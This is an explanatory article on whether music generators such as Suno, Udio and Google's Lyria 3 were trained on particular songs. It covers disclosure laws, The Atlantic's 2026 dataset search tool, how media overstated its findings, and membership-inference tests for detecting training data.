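The record companies argued that Suno and Udio had copied their recordings, and cited songs that the two generators had produced. When they gave Suno the lyrics of "Johnny B. Goode" and a description of its style, it produced a song with the chorus's distinctive rhythm and some of its melody. They did much the same with Udio, using Frank Sinatra's "My Way". Suno and Udio replied that Spotify has hundreds of recordings of each song, so their models could have picked up the tune from any of them.

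This objection is a good one, because a familiar melody in an output suggests that the training data contained the composition in some form but is weak evidence of whose recording it was. It made little difference, though, because Suno and Udio both said that many recordings by Universal Music Group, one of the record companies, were probably in the data anyway. "This case is not a 'whodunnit'", both companies wrote in their filings. The admission fitted their legal strategy, because the record companies were suing only over copies made for training, and Suno and Udio planned to argue that such copying is fair use.

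### What disclosure laws ask for

Musicians who hadn't sued had no way to demand even this much. California tried to change that with Assembly Bill 2013 (2024), which took effect in January 2026. *Civil Code section 3111* requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites before they offer Californians a generative AI system or a substantially modified version of one. The rule covers free and paid systems released since the start of 2022.

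The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets. *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the law does not define "high-level", set up a mechanism for compliance or address trade secrets. A developer can therefore plausibly claim to comply without naming any songs.

Suno posted a page under this law. Suno's *CA AB 2013 Disclosure* has no date, but its description of the sources was online by mid-May 2026. It lists these sources:

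- content from Suno's users, and information about their activity
- "certain other licensed content", acquired through partnerships
- descriptions written by language models
- publicly available instrument samples, for a tool that does not generate music

The page gives the total as more than 100 million music files and says that Suno began collecting data in 2023. It also says that the material may be "subject to intellectual property protection", but doesn't say how much is protected or who owns it.

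This list omits the open internet, which Suno had acknowledged in court in 2024 as the source of its recordings. Suno wrote on the page that its models "were developed" using the listed sources, and did not limit the statement to particular versions. Unless Suno meant only its newer models, for which it may have changed its sources, the page is incomplete.

The total of 100 million files may also be less informative because it could include many songs generated by earlier Suno models. Suno says the amount of available data is "consistent with" the number of songs its service has generated, which suggests that much of the data is such output. A new model could then learn patterns that an earlier one had learned from "Low Tide", even if the recording was no longer in the training data, and a summary that lists only "user content" would not show this.

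The European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary should be detailed enough to help copyright owners enforce their rights and name the main collections of data, but it need not list individual works. The requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market.

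The main difficulty for musicians is that the rule covers "general-purpose" models, which the Act describes as able to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The developer of a model that only makes music could argue that the rule does not apply to it. If the rule does apply, it could be more useful than Suno's Californian page, because developers would be expected to name any well-known public collection they had trained on.

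### Google's right to use the music

Google released Lyria 3 in its Gemini app on 18 February 2026. The model's official documentation, Google DeepMind's *Lyria 3* (2026), says the training data was audio with text captions, and Google removed duplicates and filtered the data for safety and quality. It does not state where the music came from or how much was used.

Google's announcement was vague too. The company said it had been "very mindful of copyright and partner agreements", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google just launched Lyria 3*. When a Billboard journalist asked for more, a Google representative replied that Lyria had trained only on music that the company and YouTube had "a right to use" under their terms of service, partner agreements and applicable law, according to MusicRadar's *A fun, unique way to express yourself*. Google repeated this almost word for word the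 next month in *Lyria 3 Pro*, its announcement of a version that generates longer tracks.

The statement lists three possible legal grounds for using a song, but not which songs Google used or which ground applied to each. The partner agreements are presumably contracts with companies such as record labels. "Applicable law" could include fair use, which requires no permission. "A right to use" therefore does not necessarily mean that the owner of every song agreed to AI training.

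Google explained the first ground, its terms of service, more fully on 8 June 2026, when it asked a judge in Illinois to dismiss a suit by independent musicians over Lyria 3. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists’ Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit*, Google mainly argued that the artists had licensed their music to YouTube by uploading it, and that the licence covers what they are suing over. Under this argument, the songwriter of "Low Tide" gave permission when she put the song on YouTube, even if that was years before Google had a music generator. The argument is weaker if a fan uploaded the song, because a fan normally has no rights to license.

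Suno relied on fair use for music it had found on other companies' websites, whereas Google runs YouTube and has a contract with every uploader. Neither company's statement lets musicians check whether a particular song was used. Musicians with music on YouTube can conclude only that Google believes it is allowed to train Lyria 3 on their music.

Google disclosed more about a smaller model, Magenta RealTime 2, which its Magenta team released in June 2026. Magenta makes AI tools for musicians. The model generates music continuously while a musician plays, and anyone can download it. The team says it trained the model on about 71,000 hours of "mostly instrumental stock music from a variety of sources". Libraries license stock music for uses such as videos and advertisements. Magenta had described the first version's training data in similar terms, with about 190,000 hours of music.

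Magenta doesn't name its suppliers either, but its description is much more useful. A singer who has never sold music to a stock library can be fairly confident that her songs are not a large part of Magenta RealTime 2's training data, a conclusion she can't draw about Lyria 3.

### Comparing the amounts in hours

The developers used different units, counting songs, clips, files or hours. The table below compares the main figures and includes two of the collections from The Atlantic's search tool for scale. The average lengths are the hours divided by the number of items.

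| Training data or collection | Items | Hours | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jukebox, 2020 | 1.2 million songs | Not given | Unknown |
| MuLan, 2022 | 44 million clips | 370,000 | 0.5 minutes |
| MusicLM's generating stages, 2023 | 5 million clips | 280,000 | 3.4 minutes |
| Stable Audio Open, 2024 | 486,492 recordings | 7,300 | 0.9 minutes |
| Suno's court filing, 2024 | Tens of millions of recordings | Not given | Unknown |
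| Magenta RealTime, first version | Not given | 190,000 | Unknown |
| Magenta RealTime 2, 2026 | Not given | 71,000 | Unknown |
| FMA dataset, full version | 106,574 tracks | 8,200 | 4.6 minutes |
| LAION's list, as counted by The Atlantic | 12.3 million tracks | About 800,000 | 3.9 minutes |

MuLan's dataset has almost nine times as many items as the one used to train MusicLM's generating stages, but only about a third more hours of audio. Stable Audio Open was trained on over four times as many recordings as the full FMA dataset contains, but fewer hours of sound, most of which did not come from a music archive.

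Suno's figure is hard to compare with the others in the table because the filing doesn't give hours. Suno used complete recordings, so three minutes each is a cautious guess. At that length, even 20 million recordings, the least that "tens of millions" can mean, would last a million hours, more than any other entry.

Hours are the better measure of how much music a model learned from, but they give little indication of how many musicians were affected. A 30-second clip of "Low Tide" is still a copy of part of the song, and the song's owner may object to it as much as to a full copy. MuLan's 44 million clips could easily involve more musicians than MusicLM's five million longer ones, though the two datasets have similar playing times.

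## What The Atlantic reported in June 2026

Apart from Stability AI's published credits, none of these disclosures let musicians look up a particular song. For an article The Atlantic published on 14 June 2026, Reisner looked for collections of recordings that any developer could obtain, rather than trying to establish which recordings each company had used. Musicians could use the magazine's search tool to see which of their songs were in such collections, but they learned much less about who had used them for training.

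### How Reisner found the datasets

Reisner wrote that he had read developers' research papers and searched the sites where they share data, both of which are largely open to the public. Researchers who train on a public dataset usually name it in their paper, and searching for that name often turns up a page where anyone can download it. Specialists could have found at least three of the four datasets this way. Few musicians would have known where to look or how to use a table of 12 million rows.

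This method misses any data that a company keeps private. Reisner described the four datasets as only examples of the many sources available to developers, and CDM called them "the tip of the iceberg". CDM also pointed out that criticizing only the datasets people can inspect punishes developers for disclosing their data.

Reisner found that the datasets include hits by Nirvana, Billie Eilish, Pearl Jam and Sheryl Crow, jazz by John Zorn and Vijay Iyer, and classical music. O'Brien (2026), in *The Atlantic created a searchable database of the music*, a story for the technology site The Verge, also named Aphex Twin, the Wu-Tang Clan and Bruce Springsteen. Reisner also mentioned "tens of thousands of minor artists". That figure is probably too low, since LAION counts 250,516 artists in its list alone and few of them can be stars.

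The thousands of downloads Reisner reported show interest, but a download count doesn't show whether the downloaders were companies or students, or whether one person downloaded the same table ten times. Music Business Worldwide wrote that each of the four had been downloaded several thousand times, which is more exact than what Reisner wrote. Probably no one has a reliable count for the anonymous list, which developers reportedly passed around in forums.

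### What the article established about use

Reisner could connect only the FMA dataset to named companies. He reported in The Atlantic that Google had written about training AI models on it and that Stability AI had used some of its songs. Google's MusicLM paper, covered in the previous section, describes such training. He wrote that "we don't currently know who has used" the other three datasets, and he attributed this to the industry's secrecy.

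Reisner's main conclusion was that the datasets primarily illustrate "the scale and variety of music easily available to AI developers". Companies often say that they use only what is freely available online. The link lists show how much music a developer can download even though nobody is supposed to get it for free. Developers fetch the audio with automated tools, some of which get past logins and advertisements. He noted that such tools violate YouTube's and Spotify's terms of service. A developer could violate a website's terms without infringing a musician's copyright, or vice versa.

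Two details in the article need correcting. Reisner described the Free Music Archive as a site that allows free personal listening but requires payment for commercial use. Readers could easily conclude that Stability AI had used music it should have paid for, but the company says it chose only tracks whose licences allow free commercial use.

To show that the datasets are large enough for commercial use, Reisner wrote that Google had trained a model on 44 million tracks in 2022. Those "tracks" were half-minute clips used to train MuLan, which does not generate music. The part of MusicLM that generates music is a better comparison. LAION's list would supply nearly three times as many hours of audio as that part was trained on, so Reisner's point holds more strongly than his own example suggests.

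### The ice dancers' song

The article opens with a case about a generator's output, which has no direct connection to the four datasets. The ice dancers were the Czech siblings Kateřina Mrázková and Daniel Mrázek. The rules for one segment of the 2025–26 season called for music in the style of the 1990s, and according to Stereogum's *Czech Olympic Ice Dancers Swap In Another AI ’90s Song*, permission to use real songs could be hard to get. A Canadian pair had to give up a Prince song because his estate refused permission. Stereogum presumed that the Czech pair chose AI music to avoid such problems.

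Their track was called "One Two" and credited to "AI". They skated to it in autumn 2025, placing second at the Lombardia Trophy in Bergamo and fifth at Skate Canada in Saskatoon, according to the International Skating Union's results page, *Ice Dance*. In November Shana Bartels, who writes the newsletter Figure Skating for Baseball Nerds, reported that the words came from the New Radicals' "You Get What You Give". Stereogum printed her transcription and found that every line except the shouts was in that song. The track's title might refer to the song too, since the original opens with a count-in. Gizmodo's *Olympic Figure Skaters Get Heat for Using AI-Generated Music* also described the borrowed lines as verbatim.

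The pair then switched to another AI-generated track, which they used at the Winter Olympics in Milan in February 2026. They placed 17th in that segment. Stereogum thought the replacement also borrowed lyrics, though fewer, this time from Bon Jovi's "Raise Your Hands", which isn't from the 1990s.

The track is weaker evidence for Reisner's inference about training than it seems, because the resemblance people recognised was in the words. CDM similarly said the case is arguably a poor demonstration of what training on music does. Many people write lyrics with a language model and then have a music generator sing them. A language model could have learned these words from a lyrics website, so the music generator may never have processed the New Radicals' recording.

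The inference may still be right. "You Get What You Give" was an international hit, and a developer collecting millions of popular songs would probably have picked it up whether or not the ice dancers had used the track.

### Replies from Suno and Google

Suno's spokesperson, Rachel Racusen, told The Atlantic that the company uses "safeguards to protect against unauthorized distribution, impersonation and manipulations". She referred Reisner to a LinkedIn post in which Suno's chief product officer wrote that reproductions of training data "should not happen". She did not answer his questions about the record companies' lawsuit or acknowledge that Suno had trained on any specific track.

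Her reply was about what Suno's generator produces and did not indicate whether Suno had used any of the four datasets. The phrase "should not happen" describes how the product is meant to work and does not rule out occasional failures.

According to Reisner, AI music companies use detection software to try to stop their products from duplicating existing songs, but neither Suno nor Udio prevents users from making songs in the style of real artists. Suno had told a court in 2024 that its generator was designed not to process requests that name an artist. Both statements can be true, because a user can describe a singer without naming them. The prompt for one of the record companies' examples included the phrase "king of pop".

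Reisner also reported that Sony had found 135,000 AI-generated tracks on streaming services under its artists' names. He added that nobody knows exactly which tools produced them. The figure is evidence of large-scale impersonation, but not of what any particular company trained on.

Hessel van Oorschot, who runs the Free Music Archive from Amsterdam, wrote to Google alleging that it had scraped the site. According to MusicRadar's *It just seems dishonest. It seems like theft*, Google replied by letter that "we believe everyone benefits from a vibrant content ecosystem". Van Oorschot called the letter "a big middle finger". He did not sue, because flying to America to take on Google "made no sense" for him.

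Google may never have scraped the site, since the researchers who published the FMA dataset had already copied the music in 2017 and anyone could download it from them. There is little doubt that Google used the music, because its own researchers named the dataset in their paper on MusicLM. Van Oorschot and Google disagreed over whether the company should have asked first, and Google does not address that in the one sentence quoted from its letter.

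The FMA dataset includes more than 250 songs by Derek Clegg, a guitarist and singer who records at home. He told The Atlantic that he had shared songs on the Free Music Archive for more than 15 years. He is happy for people to use them in the background of personal videos if they credit him, and he sells licences to those who expect to make money. He must have uploaded the songs in the dataset by April 2017, when the researchers copied the site's catalogue, almost six years before Google presented MusicLM.

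Reisner asked Clegg whether he would opt out of AI training if he could. "Yeah, definitely," he said. He objected most to companies taking the music without consent and not acknowledging how completely their products depend on musicians. He said this "just seems dishonest" and "seems like theft."

Clegg has much better grounds than a star whose hits are only in the link lists for thinking that a named company trained on his songs. He has less reason to suspect Stability AI. He charges for commercial use, which suggests that his songs carry a non-commercial licence. If they do, the company would have excluded them when it selected recordings for Stable Audio Open.

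### The AI Watchdog series

The music article is part of AI Watchdog, a series Reisner founded at The Atlantic. The name dates from September 2025, but the work began earlier. In August 2023 he reported that developers had trained language models on pirated books. In November 2024 he wrote about dialogue from films and television, which companies including Apple and Anthropic had used. Another article on books followed in March 2025, then one on YouTube videos that September. In November 2025 he wrote about Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages, in *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers* (Reisner, 2025).

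Several of these articles had stronger evidence than the music article about who used the data. The March 2025 article, for example, came with a search tool for LibGen, a large archive of pirated books and scientific papers. The Decoder's *The Atlantic's new tool lets you check if your work was used* noted that, according to court documents, Meta had used LibGen to train its Llama models. An author who found a book there could therefore point to a particular company, but Reisner's music article doesn't give someone who finds a song in LAION's list enough evidence to do the same.

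The Atlantic told users not to rely too heavily on a match, even for the earlier material. According to a notice on its AI Watchdog page in September 2025, a work's presence in a dataset is "not definitive proof that it was used". *The Atlantic Shares Tool to Search YouTube AI Data Sets* (2025), a blog post by business4you2me, reproduces the notice.

The same page undermined this advice. Its opening line invited visitors to see whose work technology companies "are using to train" their models, and a visitor who read only that line would take every match as proof. On his own website, Reisner likewise summarises the music article by saying that AI developers are "pirating millions of songs" to train their products. Some developers have copied music on that scale, as Suno's court filing shows, but the article couldn't identify anyone who had used the three link lists.

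### How the story changed in retelling

Many outlets repeated the findings but left out their limits. Most often, they wrote as if a company had trained on every listed song, as Washenko had done in Engadget. On 16 June Çıtak (2026) did the same on the technology site Dataconomy, and also wrote that The Atlantic had "created" the four databases, when the magazine had created only the search tool.

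The Polish technology site Telepolis.pl went further on 21 June, when the introduction to its article *Skąd AI kopiuje muzykę?* ("Where does AI copy music from?") credited Reisner with revealing where algorithms had "most often" found their inspiration. Reisner had no figures on how often developers used any source. CDM, otherwise careful, wrote that the datasets are "widely used as the basis for generative music products". Reisner had not shown this either, and the makers of the 9-million-song list had complained a year earlier that researchers made little use of LAION's list.

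In a newsletter, *The Crowd Misses The Data Train*, the writer Sean Bonner (2026) correctly told readers that their music could have been used for training even if they didn't find it in the tool. But in the same sentence he wrote that finding it there "means it was used for training", which The Atlantic's notice had warned users not to assume.

#### Google and Stability AI

Reisner had tied Google and Stability AI to one dataset, and Stability AI to only some of the songs in it. On 20 June O'Brien introduced all four datasets, said that it was impossible to know exactly who had used "them", and added that Google and Stability AI had both confirmed doing so. The sentence is ambiguous, and readers took it to mean more than one dataset. Goargula AI News (2026), summarising O'Brien's story, wrote that the two companies had acknowledged using "some of the datasets". The music site mxdwn wrote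 that they had admitted to using "these data sets".

The Spanish news site Qué! made the largest error. It stated in the headline of *The Atlantic publica una base de datos de música entrenar IA* (2026) that Google and Stability AI had used the database, and gave the database's size as 12 million songs in the summary. That is the size of LAION's list, which Reisner could not connect to any company. The FMA dataset is less than a hundredth as large. In Mixmag, Ross's *Artists can now check whether their music has been used* (2026) also presented the tool as a search of songs used by platforms "including Google and Stability AI".

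A musician with a song in LAION's list might wrongly conclude from Qué! that Google had confirmed training on it. Google had written only about a different collection, made up almost entirely of less famous music.

#### Suno and Udio

Other accounts named Suno and Udio, which the article did not connect to any of the four datasets. On 18 June a musician posted that The Atlantic had published a database of "the music used by suno and udio" and that it included 138 of her songs. Backlist, a site that uses a language model to rank posts by substance, ranked hers eighth for the day. Its entry, *The Atlantic’s searchable Suno and Udio training-data database* (2026), repeated the claim as fact in the headline and summary. AI Musicpreneur, a site about making music with AI, told readers that the datasets "map the copyrighted music" behind Suno, Udio and Google.

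Readers could easily assume, wrongly, that the search box searched Suno's data. Reisner discussed Suno at length, compared one of its tracks with Michael Jackson's "Thriller", and quoted the company's admission that it had trained on nearly all the decent music files on the open internet.

Many of the listed songs were probably in Suno's training data, but Suno could have found them without the lists. The article supports the claim that Suno trained on a vast amount of music from the internet, but not that it used these datasets.

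#### Twenty-one million songs

The four sizes add up to a little over 21 million, which Music Business Worldwide correctly reported as a number of recordings. The number of different songs is lower because many appear more than once.

It would be badly wrong to speak of 21 million artists. The makers' own figures for the three documented datasets are much smaller:

250,516 (LAION) + 648,118 (Sleeping-DISCO-9M) + 16,341 (FMA) = 914,975

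Adding the anonymous list of about 100,000 tracks could bring the total to roughly a million. The real number must be lower because many artists are in more than one dataset.

#### "Illegally scraping"

The full headline of the MusicRadar story said that technology giants were "illegally scraping millions of songs" to train their models. Google was the only large technology company that Reisner linked to any of the four datasets, and the FMA dataset has about 107,000 tracks. He also had not reported that the scraping was illegal. He wrote that some download tools break the platforms' terms of service, and that musicians and labels had filed at least 12 lawsuits over training on copyrighted music. None of the lawsuits had yet led to a ruling.

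Some outlets followed the article more closely. Music Business Worldwide connected Google and Stability AI only to the Free Music Archive and said that the users of most of the datasets were not publicly known. Electronic Groove warned that the tool does not confirm whether anyone trained on a given track. A month after the Atlantic article, CultureMap Austin published *11 Austin artists react to finding their music in AI training data* (2026), but its summary described the contents as songs that "may have been used" to train AI models. Reisner's evidence supports no stronger claim about the three link lists.

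## What a match in the search tool shows

The Atlantic's search tool accepts the name of an artist, song or album. According to Nialler9's *Almost every Irish and international artist you listen to is in the*, an article on an Irish music site, the tool returns the matching songs, the dataset that lists them and, if known, when the data was collected. In a notice beside the search box, quoted in Simpson's *Is your track in the datasets that are being used to train* for MusicRadar, The Atlantic warns that AI companies may leave out some works when they train, so a match is "not definitive proof" of use. It also warns that companies often use several datasets, so "the absence of a given work is also not proof" that they didn't use it.

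Both warnings are correct, but a musician can't judge from them how strongly a match suggests that a company trained on the song. That depends on which dataset lists the song and which company is in question.

### From a listing to a trained model

Suppose the tool finds "Low Tide", the invented song from the earlier sections. For the match to mean that a company got the song from that dataset and trained on it, five things have to be true:

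1. The entry leads to a recording of "Low Tide" and not to some other song.
2. The link worked when someone tried it.
3. Someone downloaded the audio as well as the table.
4. That person was working on the company's model.
5. The recording survived the company's filtering and ended up in the training data.

The evidence for each of these differs a great deal between the four datasets:

| Condition | FMA dataset | LAION-DISCO-12M | Sleeping-DISCO-9M | Anonymous list |
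|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right song | Very likely | Likely, since title and video come from one YouTube Music entry | Doubtful for some entries | Unknown |
| Working link | Not needed, except for the dataset itself | Likely at release, less so each year | Likely at release, less so each year | Unknown |
| Audio downloaded | Yes | Probably by someone, but no documented case | Probably by someone, but no documented case | Unknown |
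| Known developers | Google, Stability AI and academic researchers | None | None | None |
| Survived filtering | Depends on the model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The FMA dataset includes its recordings, so the first three conditions are rarely in doubt. There is also good evidence for the fourth. Academic papers document users other than Google and Stability AI, which OkayAfrica called the only confirmed ones. For example, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* that the developers of AudioLDM2, a research model that generates sound and music, trained several of its parts on FMA recordings.

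Filtering matters most for Stability AI, which chose the FMA recordings for Stable Audio Open by licence. The number it chose equals only about 13% of the tracks in the dataset, so a musician who finds a match would need to check which licence they gave the song. Google reported no such selection for MusicLM, its experimental generator from 2023, so a match is good evidence that the song helped to train parts of that model. A match is very weak evidence about Lyria 3, the model Google offers the public today.

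For the three link lists, no one has produced evidence that any particular company meets the last three conditions. The chance that all five conditions hold can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one. If a musician thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain company used LAION's list, the chance that the company trained on "Low Tide" because of that list is at most 10%, however accurate the entry is.

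Dates can rule out some claims. Suno described its training data to an American court in August 2024, months before LAION released its list and almost a year before Sleeping AI released its own, so neither published list can have supplied the recordings Suno described. Suno or anyone else could still have used the lists for later models.

However, the five conditions cover only one way the song could have entered the training data. A company might have got "Low Tide" from somewhere else, so the overall chance that it trained on the song may be much higher.

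### What the number of matches counts

Many musicians posted the number of songs the tool had found for them. Interspace Music's *The Atlantic Launches AI Watchdog Tool to Check Songs in Training Data* (2026) gave the numbers for the five artists with the most monthly listeners on Spotify on 26 June:

| Artist | Monthly listeners | Songs found |
|---|---|---|
| Bruno Mars | 133.6 million | 174 |
| Justin Bieber | 128.4 million | 506 |
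| The Weeknd | 113.9 million | 488 |
| Rihanna | 110.3 million | 518 |
| Michael Jackson | 109.6 million | 622 |

Interspace Music's *21 Million Copyrighted Songs Found in AI Training Datasets* reported 411 matches for Björk and 54 for the dance producer Eric Prydz. Among the artists compared, the one with the most listeners has the fewest matches, and the one with the fewest listeners has the most. The counts mostly reflect how many recordings an artist has released and how often labels have reissued them. They don't show how popular an artist is or how much any model learned from their music.

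Michael Jackson's ten solo studio albums contain far fewer than 622 songs, so most of his matches are probably remasters, remixes, live versions and tracks from compilations. The Atlantic warns that "some datasets contain multiple copies of certain works", and a song may also be in more than one dataset. The number of matches is therefore best read as an upper limit on the number of different songs.

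Some matches may be songs by another artist with the same name. Nialler9's list of artists in the datasets includes the singer Jazzy and the band Geese, and a search for such a short, common name could easily return other acts. A musician with a common name would need to check the song titles before counting the matches.

A songwriter can miss covers of her songs if she searches only for her own name. If another singer recorded "Low Tide", the entry is likely to be under that singer's name. A developer who downloaded the cover would still be copying her composition. Songwriters who mainly write for other people can find more of their work by searching for song titles and performers' names.

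An entry can also have the right title but link to the wrong video. This is probably a particular risk in Sleeping-DISCO-9M, since its makers' own examples include mismatches. The only way to be sure is to find the entry in the dataset and play the linked video.

mxdwn reported that the singer SZA found 238 matches and wrote that she was certain some of the songs were unreleased. She may be right, since a fan could have uploaded a leaked recording to YouTube, where a link list could include it. But Genius, the source of Sleeping-DISCO-9M's song details, also has pages for unreleased songs, and software searching YouTube for one of them might select a different song. Playing the video to check is therefore especially important for an unreleased song.

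### Hainbach's 151 songs

Hainbach, a Berlin musician who makes experimental electronic music, found 151 of his songs in LAION's list. That is close to Bruno Mars's total, although Hainbach has a much smaller audience.

Most of the 151 entries probably lead to his recordings. They show that his music was on YouTube Music when LAION ran its search, which he presumably knew. They also show that LAION listed the addresses of these recordings in a table for AI researchers and released it under a licence that allows commercial use. He may well not have known this, and he could fairly object to it.

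A match does not show that anyone downloaded the recordings. It is also nearly useless as evidence about Google, which runs YouTube and doesn't need someone else's list of links to it. CDM suggested that musicians could just as well search YouTube Music for likely training material, since Google claims a right to train on what people upload.

Suno probably trained on many of Hainbach's recordings if they were openly available online in decent quality. That conclusion is based on Suno's own statement in court and does not depend on LAION's list.

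### sophia_hjkl's 138 songs

The breakcore producer sophia_hjkl found 138 of her songs across two datasets and described them as "used by suno and udio". Schmahl (2026) writes in *AI Training Data 2026*, an article for the music-equipment site Gearnews, that they are practically everything she released between 2017 and 2024. In his headline, he also presents the tool as revealing whose music "Ended Up in Suno and Udio". He found some of his own projects with the tool too.

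Her post does not name the two datasets. The FMA dataset's music goes up only to April 2017, so it could include songs from just the first few months of that period, and nearly all of her matches must come from link lists. The two large lists are the most likely sources, since the anonymous list reportedly focuses on popular songs. If so, her matches are in datasets that no one has connected to a named company.

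The total could also count some songs twice. If the tool counted each dataset separately and every song was in both, 138 matches would be 69 different songs. She knows her own catalogue, though, and says nearly all of it is there, which matters more than the exact number.

She may still be right that Suno and Udio trained on her music. The case against Suno is stronger, because Suno described its sources in sweeping terms, while Udio said only that it had used "many recordings". But she can't infer from the search that these were "their datasets", as she put it. She could accurately say that two public datasets list almost everything she has released, and that Suno's statement in court makes it likely that the company trained on some of her music.

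### When the search finds nothing

A musician who finds no matches may still have had songs used for training. Lanzendörfer and colleagues put Spotify's catalogue at more than 100 million songs in 2023. The four datasets have 21 million entries, only about a fifth of that number even if none are duplicates. Most released songs are therefore missing from all four, including many that a company gathering music on a large scale would collect.

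Companies have gathered music this way without using any of these lists. OpenAI did so for Jukebox years before the first link list came out, and Suno took recordings directly from YouTube. Schmahl noted that companies that keep their sources completely secret can't show up in a search like this one.

An empty result can also have more ordinary causes. The song may be newer than the datasets, or the entry may spell the artist's name differently. LAION's software may never have reached the artist's page, or the song may be among the few per cent of LAION's entries that the tool lacks.

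An empty result is mildly reassuring only about the FMA dataset. If recordings on the Free Music Archive aren't in the dataset, perhaps because they were uploaded after April 2017, developers didn't get them from it. But someone could still have copied them from the archive's website.

A commenter on Schmahl's article searched for his band, Ivor Axeglovitch, and found nothing. He joked that this might be why AI music bored him. The empty result doesn't rule out that a generator trained on every song the band has put online.

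### Why a listing still matters

Many musicians would find this caution irrelevant. A listing shows that someone offered their song as material for AI development, and the makers of the link lists did not need the owners' consent. The companies keep their training data secret, so the owners can't prove whether their songs were used for training. It seems unfair to ask musicians for evidence that only the companies have.

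Sleeping AI and LAION both offered their lists for work on audio generation, and there is no sign that either asked the artists. Consent is less clear-cut for the FMA dataset, because its artists had agreed to let people share their music. In each case, a musician can object to the listing itself without proving that a company trained on the song.

Companies don't routinely publish their training data, so there would probably be little public evidence of whether they had used LAION's list. This also makes the lack of proof weaker evidence that they hadn't. WPLN reasonably wrote that Suno, Udio or others "could very well" have used the datasets.

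Companies' secrecy about their training data is a good reason to require more disclosure, but it doesn't make every match proof that a particular company used a song. If a musician overstates a match, the company can truthfully deny using that dataset and avoid the question of whether it used the song.

Nialler9 advises artists to screenshot their matches and reports that such results already serve as supporting evidence in lawsuits, though the article names no case. Keeping a record makes sense anyway, and it would be more useful with the dataset's name, the date and the linked video's address, because videos disappear and a title alone doesn't identify a recording.

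### Inventories and court disclosure

The best evidence would be the company's own inventory of its training data. Stability AI's published credits for Stable Audio Open come close to this. Most companies have published nothing similar, so a musician would usually need a court to order disclosure or the company to concede that it used the music, as happened with the six songs in the Munich case.

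An inventory of everything a company downloaded may include recordings it later filtered out, while an inventory of the final training data may omit recordings used to train earlier models. Titles can also be wrong. If the company still has the files, software can check for a recording by comparing its acoustic fingerprint, a short code computed from its sound, with the fingerprints of those files.

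### Testing the model itself

Researchers have also tried to determine from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given recording, which they call membership inference. Such a test can wrongly identify a song as training data (a false positive) or miss a song that the developer did use (a false negative). False positives matter more for a musician accusing a company.

In an early study, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music* (2025), Chow, Samiullah and colleagues tried several existing membership inference tests on MuseGAN, an older generator, and concluded that music was "fairly resilient" to them.

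In May 2026 Liu, Yu and colleagues reported far better results, with accuracy of up to 98.6%, a false positive rate as low as 1.9% and a false negative rate as low as 1.0%. Their test doesn't need access to the model's internals. Software writes a description of the song, and the generator makes new music from it. A second program then checks whether the song and the new music are as closely related as they tend to be when a song was in the training data. This program is trained using other generators whose training data is public.

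There are good reasons to doubt that these error rates would hold for Suno. The researchers tried the method on three open models, AudioLDM2, Stable Audio Open and Mustango, but not on Suno or Udio. They also assumed that the developer had taken no steps to defeat such a test. If the error rates did hold for Suno, a musician could test a song at home.

A more serious problem is the choice of songs. The examples of training data were existing recordings, while another AI generator, Jam, made all the examples of music outside it. The researchers did this so that both groups would have similar genres and instruments. But the program could score well by learning to recognise Jam's output, without detecting whether a song was used in training. In that case it might label almost any human recording as training data, and the false-positive rate for real musicians could be far above 1.9%.

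The Stable Audio Open experiment may also have treated tracks the model was never trained on as training data. Liu, Yu and colleagues required documented training data, but they describe their sample as 1,000 random tracks from the FMA dataset and do not mention that Stability AI selected tracks from it by licence. If they sampled the whole dataset, Stability AI had trained on at most about 130 of those tracks, and a test that identified nearly all 1,000 as training data would be wrong about most of them.

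Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attack Against Music Diffusion Models via Generative Manifold Perturbation*, made a fairer comparison. They trained two kinds of diffusion model themselves, so they knew which recordings were used, and compared these with recordings they had held back from the same collections. They add noise to a four-second clip, have the model remove it, and look for the smallest disturbance during the removal that makes the result noticeably worse. Clips from the training data tend to withstand a larger disturbance than held-back clips.

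The researchers set the test to allow 1% false positives. At that setting, it detected 13% to 20% of the training clips, depending on the model and the music, compared with 8% to 12% for the best earlier methods. They had full access to the models' parameters, which outsiders do not have for Suno or Udio.

Take the result for one of the models on FMA music, where the test found 14% of the training clips. Suppose a musician thinks it equally likely that the model did or did not train on her clip. If the test flags it, the chance that the model trained on it becomes

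0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.01) ≈ 93%

A positive result would be useful evidence, but a negative one would lower the chance only from 50% to about 46%.

The test is more informative when run on a whole catalogue. With one clip from each of Hainbach's 151 songs, it should flag about 21 clips if the model had trained on all of the songs, and about 1.5 by mistake if it had trained on none. Liu, Yu and colleagues mention an earlier study that took a similar approach. Its results for single recordings on AudioLDM2 were close to chance, but pooling many recordings made detection easier.

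This calculation assumes that the error rates apply to his music and that the results for different songs are independent. An unusual style could raise or lower the scores of all his songs together. He could check for this by running the same test on music he released after the developer finished training the model. He would still need the model's parameters, and getting them from Suno or Udio would probably require a court order.

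## How musicians, dataset makers and companies responded

The best-known reactions came a week after The Atlantic's article, on the weekend of 20 and 21 June 2026. Many musicians took a match in the search tool as proof that a song had been used to train AI. Several blamed Suno, which Reisner had not connected to any of the four datasets.

### What musicians said and wanted

SZA took her 238 matches to mean that music AI had "trained off" those songs, according to Paste Magazine's *SZA, Kenny Beats speak out against their catalogs being used*. In another post she wrote that she had yet to hear "a white AI song", and that Black artists lacked legal protection and were "the easiest to steal from". The search tool can't show whether AI music draws disproportionately on Black artists, because it only lists songs and doesn't cover what people generate.

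SZA also alleged that the DJ Diplo owned part of Suno and was trying to train it on the work of Black musicians, as Kaloi (2026) reported in *SZA Torches 'Disgusting' AI Music, Claims Diplo Is Training Models*. The posts Paste Magazine quoted contain no evidence for this. Diplo replied that he was "definitely not" an equity investor and that "the villain isn't the tech", according to AI Musicpreneur.

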